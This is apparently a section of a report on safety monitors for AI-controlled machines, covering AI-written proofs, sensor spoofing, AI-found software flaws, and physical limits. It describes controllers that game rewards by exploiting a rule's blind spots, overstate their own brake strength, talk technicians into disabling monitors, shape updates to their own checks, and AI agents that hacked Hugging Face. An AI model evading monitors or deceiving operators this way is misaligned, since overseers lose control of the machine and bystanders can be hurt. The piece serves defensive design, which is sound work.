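- Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that AI agents wrote over three million lines of proof for the core encryption of the messaging app Signal.
- In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), agents wrote most of the proof for a processor design, and the researchers reviewed about 500 lines of definitions by hand.
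- In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), Claude Code wrote about 6,000 lines of proof for part of a compiler, under human guidance.

Deciding what to prove still takes a lot of work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. To avoid writing specifications by hand, the project used each library's existing test programs and proved that they never crash. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a proof can miss a bug. In its example, the test program opens a block of data, reads from it once and closes it. The proof that this never crashes is valid. But if another program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte block, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end.

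A safety monitor is easier to prove correct than a software library because its rule may be only a few lines long. The hard part is modeling the machine's physics, and none of these projects proved anything about a moving machine. AI can probably write proofs about moving machines too, but it needs measurements to find out how well a particular forklift brakes.

### What the device still has to hold

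However powerful the computer that supplies the evidence, the weak device needs a trustworthy checker, a specification and a model:

| Evidence supplied | Checker | Specification | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with a proof | proof checker | what the program may do | what each processor instruction does |
| Sequence of commands | simulator | the machine's limits | how the machine moves |
| Learned certificate | program that solves linear inequalities | the unsafe states | how the machine moves, and the range of possible commands |

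The evidence also has to fit in the device's memory. A sequence of 100 commands for each of 12 motors takes up 4.8 KB at 4 bytes per command. The xv6 proof, at 40 bytes per line, would take up 64 MB, which is 16 times the program memory of the Texas Instruments chip. For a proof of that size, a larger computer has to check the proof and sign the program before installation, and that computer becomes part of the trusted computing base.

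The model of the machine needs the most attention after installation, because machines change. If the cart's brakes wear down to half their strength, the sequence that the monitor accepted in the first cycle no longer works, because the cart would need 11 metres to stop, even if it kept braking, and the wall is 10 metres away. The monitor cannot take the new braking strength from the controller, since a controller that overstated it could get almost any sequence accepted. The monitor has to measure the braking with its own sensors or assume the weakest braking that maintenance allows.

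## What changes when the controller is capable enough to find gaps in the check?

Safety engineers mostly plan for faults that have no purpose, such as a worn relay, a bit flipped by radiation or a case the programmer overlooked. They rarely plan for a controller that reports stronger brakes than the machine has. A capable learned controller differs from these faults because it optimises for the result that training rewarded, such as parcels per hour. Even without ill intent, it tends to find whatever brings more of that result, including behaviour that the designers of the check never thought of.

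### Random faults and purposeful search

An estimate such as "one accident in 100 million hours" usually comes from multiplying how often the controller does something dangerous by how likely the check is to fail. As with decomposition in cars, this works only if the two are independent. An optimising controller can break that independence, either by working at the limit all the time or by finding situations in which the check fails.

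Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot arm's controller gives a dangerous command once in 100,000 hours by accident. The check could miss this command for either of two reasons:

- **A stuck relay.** The relay sticks once in 5 million hours, and a test every 10,000 hours finds the fault. A stuck relay therefore goes unnoticed for 5,000 hours on average, so the chance that it is stuck at any given moment is 5,000 / 5,000,000, or 1 in 1,000.
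- **A blind spot in the rule.** For 1 in 1,000 combinations of load, speed and position, the monitor wrongly calculates that the arm can still stop in time.

Either way, the accident rate is

$$10^{-5} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-8} \text{ per hour}$$

Suppose the controller earns more reward for going faster, so it tries to exceed the limit once a second, using a different combination each time.

| Controller | Average time until a stuck relay causes an accident | Average time until the blind spot causes one |
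|---|---|---|
| Dangerous by accident, once in 100,000 hours | 100 million hours | 100 million hours |
| Tries to exceed the limit every second | 5 million hours | 17 minutes |

Constant pressure from the controller makes the relay only 20 times more dangerous, because the relay still sticks at its own rate (leaving aside extra wear). The chance of hitting the blind spot was negligible, but under constant pressure the controller is certain to hit it within a shift and can then return to it any number of times. The blind spot is also the same in all 1,000 robots, whereas their relays stick at different times.

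On average, the monitor blocks about 1,000 attempts before one gets through. If the monitor stays tripped until a person resets it, and each reset takes five minutes, those attempts cause about 83 hours of stoppages, which somebody would surely notice. Engineers can also track the blocked attempts with a counter that takes two bytes of memory, possibly less than any other warning would need. The counter gives no warning if the controller found the blind spot earlier, during training in a simulator that included the monitor.

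Some guarantees do not depend on such an estimate. The proof that the cart stays in its safe set covers every command, including those from a controller that is searching for gaps in the check. But the proof relies on assumptions, and a capable controller may find circumstances in which one of them is false.

### Harm that the rule does not mention

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. A widely shared video also showed one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety".

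A distance rule like RSS would not have caught this. A closed lane is often empty, and with no car ahead there is no following distance to keep. Treating traffic cones as obstacles would hardly help. If the cones stand 12 metres apart, a car two metres wide can drive between them with five metres on each side. The rule would also allow a car to pass a patrol car at a safe distance.

"Never enter a closed lane" is a safety property, and a monitor could enforce it with one bit of memory if it had a sensor for closed lanes, but no such sensor exists. The car has to interpret cones, signs and the behaviour of the police, which takes a large learned model, the kind of component the monitor is supposed to check. Road crews could send each closure to a small map on board, but the guarantee would then depend on every crew reporting every closure on time.

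The DMV chose a much cruder rule. Its order bars Waymo from "operating or testing its driverless vehicles on all California freeways", according to a spokesperson quoted in Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). A small device could enforce that with a position sensor and a map of freeway entrances. The rule keeps the cars out of freeway construction zones, but it also prevents every harmless freeway trip and does nothing about closures on city streets, where the cars may still drive.

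Waymo's cars probably misjudged the road, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they were exploiting a rule. But an optimising controller would encounter the same gap more often. If training rewards a controller for short journeys and nothing penalises driving in closed lanes, the controller has an incentive to use an empty one.

The same thing can happen with a robot arm rewarded in training for parcels moved per hour. Suppose a monitor limits the arm to 1 m/s. Dropping a parcel from one metre is quicker than setting it down, and the parcel hits the floor at 4.4 m/s although the arm never exceeds its limit. A fault might make the arm drop a parcel occasionally, but a controller that has learned that dropping is faster might drop every parcel. Engineers can add a rule that the gripper may open only close to a surface, but the controller may then find another shortcut that the rules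 don't forbid.

### Sensors that somebody can falsify

A monitor can allow for a sensor error of limited size, but an attacker who controls a sensor can choose any error. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, from October 2026, works out when a Simplex monitor can still make the right decision under such an attack. Its example is a mobile-phone network in which a learned controller balances the load between cells. The monitor relies partly on reports from phones, and an attacker can control some of those reports by buying phones.

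Suppose the attacker controls at most $q$ of the monitor's measurement channels, and the monitor doesn't know which ones. The paper proves that the monitor can guarantee safety, without interrupting the controller while everything is fine, only if it could still work out the system's state after losing *any* $2q$ channels. Without measurement noise, this condition is also sufficient.

A forklift example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the forklift's monitor has two speed sensors, one of which may be false. If one reads 1 m/s and the other 3 m/s, the monitor cannot tell which is right. With a third sensor, it can, because the two correct sensors agree. The monitor could then lose any two sensors and still have one that measures the speed, which is what the condition requires for $q = 1$. To handle two false sensors, it would need five. The sensors can be of different types.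 One of the three could be a position sensor, for example, because a few position readings also give the speed.

If the condition fails, an attacker can make a safe course of events and a dangerous one produce exactly the same readings. A faster chip or a better detection program cannot help, because nothing in the readings distinguishes the two courses of events.

The paper describes two ways to make the condition easier to meet. One is to have the monitor compute only what is needed to determine whether the system is safe. In a simulated ring of six cells with eight measurement channels, the monitor tolerated one false channel when safety depended on the load in every cell, two when it depended on only one cell, and three when it depended only on the total load. This doesn't always help, since the limit was still one when safety depended on three alternating cells.

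The other way is to give the monitor channels that the attacker cannot reach. If these alone are enough to work out the state, the monitor still works when all the other channels are false at once. In the simulated network, three counters inside the base stations were enough, and they raised the number of tolerable false channels from two to six. This is probably the more useful of the two methods for a robot. If an arm's monitor has its own wired sensor on every joint, it can ignore what the controller's cameras report about the arm's speed. The paper shows that a monitor relying only on messages from the software it supervises cannot tolerate even one false channel.

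A monitor with too few sensors can still stay safe by assuming the worst state that fits its readings. The forklift's monitor would assume 3 m/s. If the forklift brakes at 2 m/s², the monitor would then reserve 2.25 metres for stopping instead of 0.25. In one simulated attack on the network, where a load above 1 was unsafe, the paper compared two monitors:

| Monitor | When the backup took over | Highest load |
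|---|---|---|
| Believes one state that fits the readings, chosen by the attacker | never | 52.9 |
| Assumes the worst state that fits the readings | step 13 | 0.58 |

The cautious monitor kept the network safe, but the attacker could still force a switch to the backup at will. These switches make a forklift lose working time, and they could be a serious problem for an aircraft that has to break off its flight each time.

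When measurements are noisy, the guarantee holds only with a certain probability. It covers an attacker who falsifies readings, but not one who changes the system itself, for example by tampering with a forklift's brakes. An attacker who creates real load with real phones is less of a problem, because the monitor then measures the true state and can respond to it.

### Paths that avoid the monitor

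AI agents have already gone beyond the bounds their operators intended. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the hack for the evaluation organisation METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

A robot's motors are easier to guard than a computer network because engineers can trace every wire that powers them. But people can switch off or replace a monitor, and a capable controller may influence those people without trying to deceive them.

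Maintenance is one opportunity for a capable controller to get around the check. Technicians sometimes have to move a machine while part of its protection is off, and they often rely on the main computer to tell them what is wrong. If the controller blames the machine's frequent stops on a faulty monitor, switching off the monitor looks like a repair. The wrong diagnosis could be unintentional, but either way a technician can guard against it by testing the monitor with an instrument that does not get its data from the controller.

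The operator who resets a tripped monitor has a similar problem, because a controller that writes fluently can usually give a plausible reason why the last stop was unnecessary. These explanations may be right most of the time, which makes operators less likely to look for themselves. The monitor should therefore show its own reading, such as "person at 0.8 metres", on a display that the controller cannot write to.

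An update can bypass even a perfect rule. The TRITON attackers tried to alter the safety controllers' program, and an attacker who succeeds no longer needs to find a gap in it. A digital signature shows that the manufacturer approved an update, but the manufacturer may have used an AI model to write or review it. If the same model also steers the robot, the controller has in effect helped to write its own check. A small proof checker can catch an update that breaks the written rule but not a change to the rule itself, so a person has to read any changes to the rule.

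The monitor also checks only its own machine. If the main computer can send commands to a warehouse's doors and cranes, a check on the forklift's motors does not limit what the computer does with the doors and cranes.

### Flaws in the trusted code

*SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, concludes that by November 2026 AI agents had found, confirmed and patched flaws in real software without human help. A small model like TurboVLA, trained only to move a robot, cannot do this. The concern is a general model that plans the robot's work, or an attacker who uses such a model.

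These searches have found many flaws in embedded devices. In *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the security company Forescout used Claude models and existing tools to examine ten network stacks, the programs that let devices communicate. The team confirmed 99 flaws, 66 of them previously unknown. The affected software runs in industrial and medical equipment, among other products. The search took about 10 hours and the confirmation another 80, compared with roughly nine months of manual analysis in an earlier project. The models cost at most about $2,300, or $23 per confirmed flaw, excluding the researchers' work and the cost of building the system. Fewer than a third of the 312 distinct candidate flaws were real.

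The code that starts a computer is a more worrying case because signed updates depend on it. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw that the company's model found in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. The flaw can be used to bypass Secure Boot, which is supposed to let only approved software start. People had missed it for 18 years, but Google's AI also found it independently, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), so others could probably have found it too. *Mjolnir* (2026) directs AI agents at the firmware and circuit designs of the security chips that such startup checks often rely on.

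Kovacs (2026) reports in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* that an unreleased OpenAI model found 948 distinct flaws in the Linux kernel and built a working attack for each, at about $1,280 per flaw. A monitor that shares a processor with its controller under Linux relies on the security of the whole kernel. A smaller kernel reduces the risk but does not remove it. Heiser mentions critical flaws in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems built on small kernels.

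#### Whether proofs helped

The best direct test of proved code comes from lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, a language for both programs and computer-checked proofs. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent then attacked it. The author had removed the proofs and documentation so that the agent would not know the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran the program more than 105 million times on varied inputs and found no memory errors in the proved code. It did find two flaws elsewhere:

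- The part that reads archive files, which had no proof, crashed on a 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes of data.
- Lean's runtime, which every Lean program relies on, could reserve about 23 bytes of memory for a far larger amount of data and then write past the end.

seL4 shows a similar pattern. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists a critical flaw that let a program with certain permissions crash the kernel on some 32-bit Arm processors. All earlier versions had the flaw, including proved ones, because the proofs assume that the operations for managing the processor's cache work correctly. Another critical flaw, in an unproved version for x86 processors, could let an attacker run code inside the kernel. The release notes do not credit AI with these discoveries.

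| Code | Proof | Flaws reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | none | 948 |
| Ten embedded network stacks | none | 99 confirmed, 66 of them new |
| lean-zip | compression and decompression | none in the proved code, one in the unproved part, one in Lean's runtime |
| seL4 16.0.0 release | most of the kernel, in some versions | two critical: one where the proofs rely on an assumption, one in an unproved version |

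The counts are not directly comparable because the searches differed in size and effort, and one weekend of testing cannot show that lean-zip has no other flaws. Still, the proved components clearly fared better, and the flaws found in them were in parts the proofs did not cover. The assumptions behind a monitor's proof therefore deserve as much attention as the proof itself. For example, if seL4 crashes, the monitor running on it also stops working, so the machine needs a separate watchdog to bring it to a safe stop.

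Proof checkers can have flaws too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in Lean, which the company found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Given a request for one byte of text at an impossibly distant position, Lean's logical definition returned an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. A proof that used both results could show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from such a contradiction. Lean then displayed a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. The core that checks proofs was sound, but this proof also relied on the compiler, as a list of the proof's assumptions would have shown. A device that accepts proofs from an untrusted model should therefore reject any proof with an assumption that is not on a short approved list.

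Lean's developers fixed the problem completely within five days. Fixing machines takes much longer. Anthropic warned that the EDK II fix could take months to reach servers, and some of the devices with flaws in their network software no longer have a manufacturer to update them. A safety chip may also need a new approval after every change. Leaving risky code out from the start is usually better. The thermostat monitor written in Copilot has no network connection, opens no files and runs no other programs, so most of the flaws described here could not occur in it.

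### Limits that hold whatever the controller does

Despite all these gaps, some limits do not depend on the controller's intentions. Suppose the motor and gears of a robot arm physically cannot move it faster than 0.25 m/s. If the moving parts weigh 10 kg, the energy of their motion is at most

$$\tfrac12 \times 10 \times 0.25^2 \approx 0.3 \text{ joules}$$

A one-kilogram bag of sugar has about the same energy after falling three centimetres. A slow arm can still crush a hand against a wall, so it also needs a force limit. Both limits hold whether the controller has a billion parameters or a trillion, and nobody has to read its reasoning or find out whether it is honest. The limits also hold if the controller has their exact values.

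The best argument that a simple check is enough for a machine with bounded power is that so little has to be trusted. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* calls Simplex close to the only practical option for a control loop that leaves no time for explaining decisions, because engineers have to verify only the backup and the switch. Heiser (2026) describes seL4 as the most solid foundation for reliable computing systems and as free of bugs in a strong sense, subject to the assumptions of its proofs.

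Anjana Rajan, a former White House cybersecurity official, is more sceptical of verified parts. According to the summary of her keynote in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), every component may behave exactly as proved while the whole system remains unpredictable. Heiser and Rajan both discuss computer systems in general, but the same disagreement arises over robots.

What changes depends mostly on how much harm the machine can do without exceeding its limits. An arm that moves steel parts behind a fence can do little more than damage the parts, so limits on its force and reach are probably enough, however capable its controller becomes. If the same arm sorts tablets in a pharmacy, it can put the wrong tablet in a patient's box using less than 0.3 joules. A limit on energy does not prevent that, so the pharmacy needs a separate check of the tablets.

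For a car, even the physical danger remains. A 1,500 kg car has 675,000 joules of kinetic energy at 30 m/s and about 1,700 at a walking pace of 1.5 m/s. No speed limit would make the car both harmless and useful on a motorway. Its safety depends on where it drives, so the check needs reliable information about the road and the people on it.

Rajan's point matters more when many machines share a controller. Suppose 1,000 delivery robots each keep to a speed limit and stop whenever the controller is uncertain. If an update triggers this stop in all of them at once, they could block crossings across a city and hold up ambulances. Every monitor would correctly report that its own robot was standing still, which is normally the safe state. Preventing this would take a fleet-wide rule, such as a limit on how many robots may be on the same street, and a device that counts them independently of the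 controller.
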